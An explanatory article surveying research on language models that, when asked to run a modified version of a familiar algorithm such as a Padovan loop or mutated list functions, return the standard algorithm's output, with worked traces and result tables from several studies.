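# When a language model runs the textbook algorithm instead of the variant in the prompt

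## Running pseudocode inside a language model

Pseudocode describes a procedure in the form of a computer program, with loops, conditions and named variables, but without the strict grammar of a programming language. Programmers have long used it to explain algorithms to one another, and people now also put it into prompts for large language models. The prompt contains a procedure and an input, and the model has to reply with the output. Some systems pass the job to a code tool, which runs the procedure as a real program. Without a tool, the model has to generate the output as text, the same way it writes a poem or a summary.

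Procedures in prompts often resemble well-known algorithms, such as bubble sort or the loop that computes the Fibonacci numbers. The *textbook version* of such an algorithm is the standard form repeated in textbooks, lecture notes and public code. A *variant* is a deliberately changed form that gives different results on at least some inputs, such as a sort that stops after two passes through the list. *Reversion* happens when the prompt specifies a variant and the model gives the textbook version's result.

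### Why people run procedures this way

There is little reason to run pseudocode inside a language model when the task is pure calculation. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), who study long additions, multiplications and puzzle moves in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, concede that such tasks have no direct practical interest, because a model can easily write code for them. There is more reason to do it when a procedure mixes calculation with judgement. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of counting the sarcastic remarks in an essay. The counting is trivial in Python, but a function that reliably detects sarcasm is close to impossible to write. The paper's system steps through a program line by line, runs every line it can in Python, and uses the language model for the rest. To count the fruits among an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three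 plums, the model decides whether each object is a fruit, and Python adds up the numbers to get 7.

Dividing the work this way requires software around the model. A user with only a chat window puts the whole procedure in the prompt and leaves both the judging and the adding to the model.

Many of these procedures are house rules. For example, a teacher might drop each pupil's lowest mark unless the pupil missed a test, or a chess club might break ties in its league table by the date players joined. *RuleArena* (2024) is a benchmark of 816 test problems based on 95 real rules about airline baggage fees, NBA player transactions and taxes. Its rules are in ordinary prose, but people rewrite rules like these as pseudocode when they want a model to apply them the same way every time. House rules also tend to be variants of standard algorithms, as with the chess club's table, which is an ordinary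 sort with one unusual comparison.

The usual argument for pseudocode over prose is that it leaves less room for misreading. In *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions*, Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2023) wrote pseudocode prompts for 132 language tasks and compared them with prose prompts on two model families, BLOOM and CodeGen. On classification tasks, pseudocode raised the F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, by 7 to 16 points on average.

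The same idea has since spread to agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools. Agents often work from "skills", which are instructions written by human experts. In *Think with Skills*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn the relevant skills into a pseudocode plan before it acts, with numbered steps, branches, loops and a check for each result. The model then follows the plan itself, without an interpreter. Task success on a benchmark of such skills rose from 35.0% to 62.0%, but that figure reflects the whole training procedure, not just the pseudocode. In *Skill-as-Pseudocode*, Li, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of their method separately. An agent using their rewritten skills won 82 of 402 text-adventure games, compared with 47 for one that retrieved the prose originals, but only when the pseudocode came with concrete examples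 of the commands that the game accepts. The formal description of inputs and outputs alone did worse than the prose.

### Prediction in place of execution

An *interpreter* is an ordinary program that runs code exactly. It carries out one line at a time, stores each result, and treats odd-looking lines like any other. It therefore gives the correct answer for any fully computable procedure, and researchers use one to grade language models' answers.

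*Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. Applying that function repeatedly produces a reply. Pseudocode in the prompt is part of the input sequence, like the rest of the prompt. It changes which continuations are probable, often very strongly, but no component of the model is dedicated to fetching a given line and executing it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies from training data, and that these strategies are largely opaque to the people who built the models. A model can therefore get the wrong result from a correct program. This sometimes happened in *Learning to Reason via Program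 Generation, Emulation, and Search* (2024), which uses a language model in place of an interpreter and states that there is "no guarantee of correct execution".

Early language models were very bad at running pseudocode. These models are transformers, which do a fixed amount of computation in each pass that yields a token, so a model asked for the output immediately has to run the entire loop in one pass. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, had the model first write a *trace*, a step-by-step record of the variables' values as a procedure runs. Their traces alternate between the line just executed and the state of the local variables after it. On small artificial Python programs, with three worked examples in the prompt, a model with 137 billion parameters solved 11% when it answered directly and 26.5% when it wrote a trace (under a slightly looser scoring rule). After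 training on such programs, it solved 20% and 41.5%, respectively. The written values act as memory, since the model can read them back instead of holding them in its internal state. But the trace is still predicted text, so unlike an interpreter's log, it isn't guaranteed to record what happened in the machine.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long working before they answer, have made this habit the default. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 cases built from Python and C++ programs, with all tools switched off. The models had to give either the final output or the variables' values at a chosen point. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 74.8% correctly with its reasoning set to high and 25.2% with it set to minimum. On the cases made from 30 textbook algorithms, the scores were 82.5% and 20.0%.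 Even with high reasoning, accuracy on final outputs fell from 93.0% on the shorter inputs to 77.0% on the longer ones.

Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy scores like these don't show whether the model simulated the updates one by one, derived a formula for the end result, or recognised the algorithm. *AlgBench* (2026), a benchmark on algorithms, has an error category for models that depart from the method requested in the prompt, for example by using a direct formula, even if they get the right answer. On a textbook algorithm, a model that recognises it and recalls the result does as well as one that runs every line. Testing a variant distinguishes the two, because the recalled result differs from the one the modified steps produce.

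### A worked example: Fibonacci and Padovan

In the Fibonacci sequence each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. The usual loop keeps the last two numbers in variables, adds them, and shifts both along by one. For n = 10 it gives 55. The following loop looks much the same:

```
set a, b, c and d to 1
for i from 3 to n:
    set d to a + b
    set a to b
    set b to c
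    set c to d
output d
```

The loop computes the Padovan sequence, which is less well known than the Fibonacci sequence. It holds each new sum in the variable c for one pass before moving it into b, so it always adds slightly older numbers and the sequence grows more slowly. The Fibonacci rule is F(i) = F(i−1) + F(i−2), and the Padovan rule is P(i) = P(i−2) + P(i−3). Changing one letter, so that the third assignment reads "set b to d", makes the loop produce Fibonacci numbers. La Malfa and colleagues used this pair, with the function names removed, in an experiment on memorised algorithms.

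Here is the full trace for n = 10. Each row gives the values at the end of a pass, and the last column gives the Fibonacci number for the same i.

| i | d (= a + b) | a | b | c | Fibonacci |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 21 |
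| 9 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 34 |
| 10 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 55 |

(The sum in each row uses the a and b of the row above. In the last row, 5 + 7 = 12.)

The correct output is 12. If a model replies 11, it probably made a slip along the way, since neither sequence contains 11. For example, if the model writes 3 + 4 = 6 at i = 8, the 6 is stored in c, moves into b on the next pass, and makes the final sum 5 + 6 = 11. This is an *execution error*, a wrong answer that comes from a slip in carrying out the steps and does not match the textbook version's output. Some slips don't change the answer. A wrong sum at i = 9 would still give 12, because that sum is still in c when the last pass adds a and b.

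Execution errors become more frequent as procedures get longer. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 openly available models arithmetic procedures with every step spelled out. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. A simple calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows why some decline is unavoidable. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, it gets all t steps right with probability p^t. At p = 0.99, it completes the eight passes above correctly about 92% of the time, and 69 steps about half the time.

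Researchers disagree about what such failures mean. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models failed at roughly the same point on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with or without the solution algorithm in the prompt, and interprets this as a limit on their ability to follow logical steps. Raju and Netrapalli also supplied an algorithm for the puzzle and saw the same collapse, but accuracy fell along a curve they had derived from accumulating small random errors, and they conclude that reasoning is not what fails. Sinha and colleagues also blame execution, and their measurements suggest that the number of steps a model can carry out varies widely between models. On a task of looking up numbers and keeping a running total, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps without writing out its work. Its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100 in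 one reply, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100.

A capable model can easily do eight small additions, and an arithmetic mistake is very unlikely to produce exactly the tenth Fibonacci number. If the model answers 55, the natural explanation is that it gave the result of the familiar loop. Giving that answer without comment is a silent reversion.

The cause can be inferred from the number this clearly only because the output can take many values. Suppose the prompt gives a variant of a yes-or-no procedure, such as a test for prime numbers. On any input where the variant and the textbook version differ, the only wrong answer is the textbook version's answer, so a slip can't be distinguished from a reversion to the textbook algorithm.

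A model may also write "I assumed you meant Fibonacci" and then answer 55. That answer is still wrong for the loop in the prompt, and a marking script that compares only numbers will also count it as a reversion. But the user can see that the model substituted another algorithm, and can either discover a typing mistake in the loop or reply in one more message that the loop is intentional.

A careless reader could accept 11 as easily as 55, but 11 is easier to catch by checking. A second run may well give another number, since the model need not slip in the same place again, and a trace that leads to 11 contains a false sum that anyone can find by going down the rows. These checks can miss a 55 that the model gives without saying it ran the standard Fibonacci algorithm. The model may give 55 on every run, and if it writes out the Fibonacci steps, each addition is correct. A colleague who glances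 at the loop and mistakes it for Fibonacci will confirm the answer from memory or a web search.

Trying a few small inputs by hand does not help much either, because both loops give 1, 1 and 2 for n = 1, 2 and 3. They first differ at n = 4, where the Padovan loop gives 2 and the Fibonacci loop gives 3. Running the code in an interpreter would settle the matter by printing 12. The chess club could also use an interpreter, since its tie-break is plain calculation, but the person counting sarcastic remarks cannot, because an interpreter cannot judge whether a remark is sarcastic.

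## Experiments with altered versions of known algorithms

An answer of 55 to the Padovan loop looks like a reversion, but one run can't show how often models revert or which models do. To measure this, researchers test models on pairs of prompts, one with the standard form of a known algorithm and one with a slightly changed form, and compare the answers with an interpreter's output.

### Five routines and their variants

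The Fibonacci and Padovan loops are one of five pairs that La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024) tested in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*. For each standard routine, they took the code that appears most often on GitHub, changed a copy so that it gave a different output, and removed the function names from both. The table lists the pairs, with outputs for small example inputs.

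| Standard routine | Variant | Input | Standard output | Variant output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fibonacci number | Padovan number | n = 10 | 55 | 12 |
| Bubble sort, ascending | Bubble sort, descending | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Sum of the whole numbers below n | The same, but subtracting the odd numbers | n = 10 | 45 | −5 |
| Is n prime? | Is n + 1 prime? | n = 10 | no | yes |
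| Sum of Collatz numbers | Sum of the even ones only | the 7 numbers from 10 to 1 | 46 | 40 |

(A Collatz sequence halves each even number, and triples each odd number and adds one. Starting from 10, it runs 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.)

Each variant is about as long as its standard counterpart and takes about as many steps. Models make more mistakes on longer procedures, so if the variants had been longer, their length could have explained lower accuracy on them.

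GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B simulated each routine 50 times. They were prompted to think step by step and had no access to an interpreter. All three were accurate on the standard routines, but their accuracy dropped significantly on the variants. Telling them to run the code line by line helped only marginally. In the 2025 extended version, La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the models anticipate what a function does from its dominant patterns. Their other experiments support this conclusion. On long lists, for instance, GPT-3.5-Turbo often output the sorted list without working through the sorting routine.

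The five pairs can't show on their own that models ran the textbook algorithm, because La Malfa and colleagues scored only accuracy. A wrong answer to the Padovan loop counted the same whether it was 55 or 11. The drop in accuracy on the variants could also have happened because models tried to run them and made more mistakes. For example, the alternating sum switches between positive and negative totals (0, −1, 1, −2, 2), while the standard sum only grows, and models of that period may have been worse at sums that change sign.

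With the prime numbers, a model can revert to the standard test and still answer correctly, so accuracy can understate how often it reverts. The variant tests n + 1 instead of n, but for n = 8 both tests answer no because neither 8 nor 9 is prime. The two tests agree on 51 of the numbers from 1 to 100, so a model that ignored the variant's extra line and tested n itself would still score 51% on that range.

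The 2024 paper also describes a descending bubble sort on which GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 never gave the correct answer. In place of the usual comparison and swap, it has two lines, which look like this in pseudocode:

```
set list[j] to the larger of list[j] and list[j+1]
set list[j+1] to the smaller of list[j] and list[j+1]
```

These lines don't swap two elements, although the paper presents them as a more convoluted way to do so. The first line overwrites list[j], so if the smaller value was there, it is lost before the second line can use it. On the list 3, 5, 4, the full routine outputs 5, 5, 4, while a real descending sort gives 5, 4, 3. La Malfa and colleagues took their correct answers from an interpreter, so a model that recognised the purpose of the code and sorted the list properly would have scored zero. Reversion would explain the score of zero very well, but random answers would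 produce the same score.

### Measuring reversion directly

In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) examined the wrong answers themselves and introduced reversion as a measure.

The researchers produced their variants automatically by *mutation*, which means making a small edit that changes a program's output, such as replacing one operator or number. Software engineers normally use mutation to check whether a set of tests detects small faults they have added to a program.

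The procedure starts with a program and one input for it. It tries every single edit of five types:

- swapping an arithmetic operator, so that a + b becomes a − b
- swapping a comparison, so that a < b becomes a <= b
- swapping "and" and "or"
- swapping a keyword, so that "continue" (go on to the next pass of the loop) becomes "break" (leave the loop)
- changing a number, so that 1 becomes 0

An interpreter then runs each edited program on the input. The procedure throws out any that crash or give the same output as the original. From the rest, it keeps the program whose set of executed lines is most similar to the original's, picking at random if there is a tie. This avoids edits that make the program trivial, for example by ending it on the second line. If no edited program is left, the procedure drops the original too, so every original in the dataset has exactly one mutated partner.

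One of the programs is a function that cuts a slice out of a list. In pseudocode:

```
set result to an empty list
for i from 0 to length(list) - 1:
    if i >= start and i < end:
        append list[i] to result
output result
```

Given the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, a start of 2 and an end of 5, the original function outputs 30, 40, 50 (positions count from 0). The mutated version changes "i >= start" to "i > start", so it outputs 40, 50.

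The procedure requires different outputs because many edits make no difference on many inputs. Binary search, another of the programs, finds a value in a sorted list by checking the middle element and then discarding the half that can't contain the value. Its loop continues while left <= right, where left and right mark the ends of the remaining range. If a mutation changes this to left < right, both versions still find 30 in the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 immediately, because it is in the middle. When they search for 50, the range shrinks until only the last element remains. The standard version checks that element and outputs its position, 4, while the mutated version stops without checking it and outputs −1, meaning "not found".

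So a test with 50 could reveal a reversion, unlike a test with 30, because 50 is a *distinguishing input*, an input on which the variant and the textbook version give different outputs. Yang and colleagues used only distinguishing inputs, which removes the problem with the prime numbers.

Each prompt contained an input and either the original program or the mutated one. The instructions were to execute the program "exactly as written, even if it is incorrect or incomplete" and give its output. Prompts for the older models also included one worked example and an instruction to go step by step, while those for the reasoning models included no example. Every model answered each question five times.

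Yang and colleagues then calculated four scores. For the slice function, they work like this:

| | Model answers 30, 40, 50 | Model answers 40, 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt contains the original | original correctness | original reversion |
| Prompt contains the mutated version | mutation reversion | mutation correctness |

Any other answer, such as 20, 30, 40, 50, is wrong but not a reversion. When the original is a known algorithm, mutation reversion is the *reversion rate*, the share of runs on variants in which the model's answer equals the textbook version's output.

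Original reversion is useful as a control. A model given the ordinary slice function has no reason to fall back on the mutated one, which it has probably never seen. If it still answers 40, 50, it has made an error that happens to match the mutated function's output, perhaps by misreading the comparison. Such errors must also happen on mutated programs, where they look exactly like reversions.

The reversion scores exclude programs with Boolean (true or false) outputs, because every wrong answer on such a program would count as a reversion. The correctness scores include these programs.

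### Results on common list functions

The first dataset consists of functions that any model should know. GPT-4o suggested 100 common operations on lists, and Yang and colleagues added ten sorting algorithms and two search algorithms. GPT-4o then wrote the code and three short inputs for each of the 112 functions.

The table gives the results in percent, with the reasoning models in the last three rows. The last column is 100 minus the percentages of correct answers and reversions. It is approximate because the reversion scores leave out the Boolean programs.

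| Model | Correct on originals | Correct on mutated | Reversion on mutated | Other errors on mutated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 85.4 | 31.6 | 55.5 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 94.1 | 58.7 | 29.7 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 97.1 | 70.3 | 22.4 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.3 | 68.1 | 28.5 | 3.4 |
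| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 3.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 100.0 | 95.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

DeepSeek-Coder-7B gave the original function's output more often than the correct one. GPT-4o, which made no mistakes on the originals, got 19.9% of the mutated functions wrong. Most of these errors were reversions, which account for 16.0 of the 19.9 points, or about 80%. The true share depends on how GPT-4o did on the Boolean functions. It would be about 72% if, for example, a tenth of the functions were Boolean and GPT-4o got all of those right, and above 80% if it did worse on the Boolean functions than on the others.

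Coincidence can't explain these numbers. If mistakes often happened to produce the other version's output, they would have done so in both directions. But on the original functions, the models gave the mutated version's output in at most 3.1% of runs, and GPT-4o never did.

In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters cut other errors from 11.6% to 0.5%, but reversion only fell from 29.7% to 26.1%, and the 14-billion model reverted less than the 32-billion one. The largest model could evidently carry out the steps of functions like these, and almost all of its remaining mistakes came from giving the result of a different function. A user who judged a model by its arithmetic would therefore be misled about how well it runs variants.

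Whether a model was a reasoning model affected its reversion rate much more than its size did. QwQ-32B had a reversion rate of 3.0%, compared with 26.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has the same developer and number of parameters. OpenAI's o3-mini never reverted. DeepSeek-Coder was released in November 2023 and QwQ only 16 months later, in March 2025.

Reversion also depended on the length of the function. On functions of around 15 lines, DeepSeek-Coder-33B reverted in 77% of its answers to mutated versions, and its accuracy was 80 points lower than on the originals. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-4o also reverted more on longer functions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini stayed close to perfect at every length.

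On the original functions, by contrast, accuracy stayed high regardless of length. This suggests that the model may have recognised the functions and recalled what they do, in which case length would hardly matter. If it had worked through every line, it would have had more chances to make a mistake in longer functions, so its accuracy should have fallen.

### Random programs and contest solutions

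To test models without a familiar algorithm to fall back on, Yang and colleagues generated 100 programs by sampling at random from a small language of list operations they had defined, then translated them into Python. A typical program drops elements from one list, puts another list inside a new one and picks out an element by position, with no discernible purpose. They then mutated these programs using the same procedure as for the list functions.

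Mutation made almost no difference here. DeepSeek-Coder-7B was right on 24.6% of the original programs and 24.2% of the mutated ones, and GPT-4o was right on 91.3% of the originals and 93.5% of the mutated ones. Reversion on the mutated programs was below 8% for every model and about as common as on the originals. The older models' accuracy did fall with length, as one would expect if they were running the code.

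DeepSeek-Coder-7B got 75.8% of the mutated random programs wrong, but only about 6% of those errors (4.8% of all the programs) matched the original program's output. On the mutated list functions, around 81% of its errors matched the original function's output. A weak model makes errors on all kinds of programs, but its errors match the original's output mainly when the program resembles a familiar one.

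The third dataset contains solutions that people submitted to LeetCode, a website that runs programming contests, each with an input from the contest's public tests. Yang and colleagues split the problems by date. 184 are from May to August 2023, before any of the models' training data ended, so the models may have seen their solutions in training. The other 190 are from August 2024 or later, after the training data ended, so the models should not have seen those solutions.

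The next table gives two figures in each cell, in percent, for the earlier and the later problems.

| Model | Correct on mutated | Reversion on mutated | Reversion on originals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 16.1 / 18.4 | 18.5 / 10.2 | 6.8 / 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 24.0 / 25.5 | 29.8 / 16.0 | 10.6 / 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 68.0 / 69.1 | 18.3 / 13.3 | 4.1 / 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.9 / 79.6 | 12.2 / 8.6 | 1.4 / 3.7 |
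| QwQ-32B | 95.8 / 95.5 | 2.0 / 3.3 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.8 / 98.5 | 3.6 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| o3-mini | 99.9 / 99.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.1 |

The control matters more here than it did for the list functions. Most of DeepSeek-Coder-7B's apparent reversions on the later problems are probably coincidental slips, since it gave the original's output for 10.2% of the mutated programs but also gave the mutated version's output for 9.3% of the originals. Subtracting the second rate from the first roughly corrects for coincidence. This leaves about 11 percentage points for GPT-4o on the earlier problems and 5 on the later ones, and about 19 and 3 for DeepSeek-Coder-33B.

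Having seen a particular program in training therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the reversion on contest solutions. Yang and colleagues suggest that new solutions still contain common programming patterns, and that the older models fall back on those. This would matter for anyone who writes a procedure from scratch, because even a new procedure may contain a loop that nearly matches one in thousands of public programs.

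### From Python programs to procedures in prompts

Both teams tested working Python programs, in which every symbol has one exact meaning, and not pseudocode. Pseudocode leaves more to interpretation, which might make a model more likely to fill the gaps with the standard algorithm. It also looks less like the public code the model has seen, which might make reversion less likely. The reversion rates above don't show which effect is stronger.

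The mutations also differ from the changes people make on purpose. Changing one >= to > in a function looks like a typo and is about the smallest change a program can have. A chess club that breaks ties by joining date has a reason for its unusual comparison and would probably mention the joining date explicitly. A deliberate variant may also differ from the textbook version in several places, which makes it harder to overlook. But Yang and colleagues told the models in every prompt to follow the program even if it was incorrect, and the older models still often reverted to the textbook version. Someone who pastes in a procedure without such an instruction could see higher rates of reversion.

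GPT-4o gave the list functions meaningful names, and the mutated versions kept them, so a function called "slice" no longer did quite what its name described. The random programs had names like f1 and v2, so the much higher reversion on list functions could come partly from the names and not just from the familiar code. La Malfa and colleagues removed the function names and still found a large drop in accuracy, which suggests that names are not the whole explanation, but their papers don't break down the wrong answers. Testing their anonymous variants with Yang and colleagues' scoring would separate the effect of names from the effect of familiar code.

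Most of the input lists also had only a few elements, so a model that followed the code had few steps to carry out and few chances to make a mistake. A real league table might have 40 players. Yang and colleagues varied the length of the program but did not systematically vary the length of the input, so the near-perfect scores they report for reasoning models apply to short inputs.

Finally, the scoring looks only at the final answer, so the reversion rates don't separate silent reversions from those that the model announced.

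### Studies of newer models

The newest models in Yang and colleagues' experiment date from early 2025. Several studies from 2026 run similar tests on more recent models, but each changes either the task or the kind of edit.

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) made similar edits but asked for unit tests instead of outputs. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result against an expected value, so writing one involves predicting the output. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Java and Python programs from a public collection. Each edit changed the behaviour of a single line. The models saw only the edited program, and the prompt asked for tests that it would pass.

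One program reads a number n and then n strings, and prints how many different strings there were. The edit makes the loop run n − 1 times, so the program ignores the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test for the edited program with ten different strings and an expected output of 10, but the program prints 9.

Across all eight models, 23,977 of 119,163 tests for edited programs failed, and more than 99% of the failing tests passed on the original program, as they would if the model had reverted to it. The study's design pushes this share up. Haroon and colleagues kept only programs for which all of a model's tests had passed before the edit, which removed many of the programs on which that model tends to make mistakes. Test writers also have some reason to state what a program should do, so a model that took n − 1 for a bug might have written a test to expose it, despite the instruction to write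 passing tests.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the 99%. When they made edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as adding an empty branch, the average pass rate fell from 100% to 79%. Those failures can't be reversions, since both versions give the same output. If models write so many plainly wrong tests after a harmless edit, one would expect them to write some for the other edited programs too, yet a share above 99% means they wrote almost none. The example with the ten strings shows that GPT-5.2 can revert on a one-line change, but the overall share is less certain.

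Models can make the same mistake when they describe code. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) includes a mutated function that checks whether a list has fewer than one element. The model's summary still described a check for more than one, as in the original function. This is a problem for anyone who checks whether a model has understood a procedure by asking it for an explanation.

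Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, also asked models to predict outputs but did not change what the programs do. They took short Python functions from CRUXEval, a well-known benchmark, and gave each function ten new inputs. GPT-5.2 was right on 99% of the original inputs and 80% of the new ones, while Gemini 3 Pro was right on 99% of both. GPT-5.2 got every new input right for only 56% of the functions, compared with 97% for Gemini 3 Pro. When they kept the original inputs but renamed the variables or rearranged the code without changing its results, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to about 76%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed between 96% and 98%.

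Spiess and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt to track data types and report any error the program would raise. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original inputs then dropped from 99% to 76%, the same as on the new inputs with that prompt. In a small share of cases it now predicted errors that would not occur, but this accounts for only a few points of the drop. GPT-5.2 may have memorised many of the benchmark's questions and answers, and recalled them less reliably when the wording changed. If so, it was recalling results instead of running code, which also happens in a reversion. One test would be to check whether its wrong answers on new inputs matched the benchmark's original outputs, but Spiess and colleagues scored only whether each answer was right.

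Their setup also did little to make GPT-5.2 work through the code. They used the default settings and a prompt that told the model to output only the answer. Reasoning settings made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, so GPT-5.2 might do much better with more reasoning.

Chen and colleagues used unaltered programs, so their results include no reversion rate. They do show that the models of 2026 still fail on some of these programs. On a long library routine for optimising flows through a network, the best model setting answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the other six settings got none right.

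## Familiar symbols given new meanings

The variants described so far change a program's text but not the meaning of its symbols. A prompt can also do the opposite, by keeping a familiar loop but stating that + means subtraction. Programmers call this operator overloading. In Python, for example, they can define a type of number for which 10 + 3 gives 7. The chess club would do something similar if its procedure stated that "A > B" means A is higher in the table, since a higher place has a smaller number.

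A programming language's *semantics* are the rules that define what each of its symbols does. A model that ignores a redefined symbol gives the answer the program would produce with the symbol's usual meaning. This is also a reversion, but to the usual meaning of a symbol and not necessarily to a known algorithm.

### A small language with written rules

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can run programs by rules given in the prompt. ("Priors" are the expectations a model has from training, before it takes the details of the prompt into account.) The paper's benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a cut-down version of the programming language C with whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, if-else branches and while loops. Each prompt contains a program, written rules for every operation, and instructions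 to act as an interpreter, use only these rules and assume that they are correct. The model must give the final value of every variable.

The rules come in two formats. The first, the notation of the K framework (a software system for defining programming languages), has 36 rules. The second, small-step semantics, breaks each operation into the smallest possible steps and has 78. For example, K has one rule for addition, while the small-step format has one for working out the left side, one for the right side and one for adding the two numbers.

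Thimmaiah and colleagues then changed the rules in two ways:

- *Swapped operators.* Twelve common operators trade meanings in pairs: + with −, * with /, < with >, <= with >=, == (equal) with != (not equal), and "and" with "or".
- *New symbols.* Every operator and keyword gets an unfamiliar symbol from the Caucasian Albanian script, but the operations stay the same.

This is the K rule for addition, followed by the rule for + after the swap and the addition rule with a new symbol. (★ stands in for a letter of the script.)

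```
ordinary:      I1 + I2  =>  I1 +Int I2
swapped:       I1 + I2  =>  I1 -Int I2
new symbol:    I1 ★ I2  =>  I1 +Int I2
```

I1 and I2 are any two whole numbers. The left side is what appears in the program, and the right side is what the interpreter does with it, so "+Int" always means real addition. If a is 10 and b is 23, one line of a program works out like this (with € for the new assignment sign):

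| Rules | Line in the program | Value of ans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | ans = (a + b) | 33 |
| Swapped | ans = (a + b) | −13 |
| New symbols | ans € (a ★ b) | 33 |

The prompt also includes a worked example with the same two numbers and the answer 33. The example's template has a slot for whichever symbol means addition, so with swapped operators it should read "a - b". If so, the prompt demonstrates one operator's new meaning as well as stating it.

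A model could fail this test because it can't read the notation. To check this, Thimmaiah and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions that asked them to pick either the formal rule that matched an English description or the description that matched a rule. There were 200 questions of each type for each set of rules. The wrong options were as similar as possible to the right one, such as another of the three small-step rules for addition. Most models got nearly every question right, even with the swapped rules. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini scored only 80% to 90% when picking small-step rules, mostly because they confused neighbouring rules. So in general the models understood what each rule meant when they saw it on its own.

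### Results on short programs

The main test uses 162 short programs adapted by hand from solutions to coding problems. The median program has 19 lines and runs for 20 steps. An answer counts as correct only if every variable is right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ordinary rules, swapped operators and new symbols, in that order.

| Model | K rules | Small-step rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
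| Llama-3.3-70B, with written working | 75 / 3 / 56 | 77 / 2 / 48 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-32B | 93 / 21 / 72 | 95 / 3 / 77 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 / 71 / 82 | 98 / 7 / 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 41 / 84 | 100 / 63 / 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 / 79 / 94 | 100 / 79 / 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 97 / 94 | 99 / 98 / 100 |

(All but Llama are reasoning models. DeepSeek-Qwen-32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.)

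The scores with ordinary rules don't show that a model used the rules. Llama also scored 75% when the prompt contained only the program, and GPT-5-mini scored 100%. These models can already interpret + in C, so they can ignore the rules without scoring lower, except when the operators are swapped.

For every model except Gemini, swapping the meanings of familiar operators lowered scores far more than introducing new symbols did. Under the K rules, Llama lost 19 points with new symbols and 72 with swapped operators. This suggests that looking up definitions is not the main difficulty, because new symbols force a model to look up every sign, even the one for assignment, while a swapped program looks like ordinary code. The obvious explanation is that an unfamiliar letter has no strong usual meaning to compete with the rule.

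New symbols still caused some errors. A language model may need several tokens for one letter of a rare script, which makes the prompt longer and perhaps harder to process. Thimmaiah and colleagues checked this on GPT-4o-mini by substituting symbols that take a single token each. Its accuracy with written working and K rules barely changed, from 18.1% to 16.9%. (Their main results give 38% for the first of these settings, a difference they don't explain.)

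With swapped operators, QwQ scored 71% with the K rules but only 7% with the small-step rules. The programs were the same, and three repeated runs differed by only a point or two. The notation is one possible cause. A K rule writes real addition as "+Int", so it can't be confused with the + in the program. A small-step rule has a calculation above a line and the matching piece of program below it, and both use plain signs. After the swap, the rule for + has a minus sign above the line and a plus sign below. A model might apply the new meaning of −, which is addition, to the calculation too, and add instead of subtracting.

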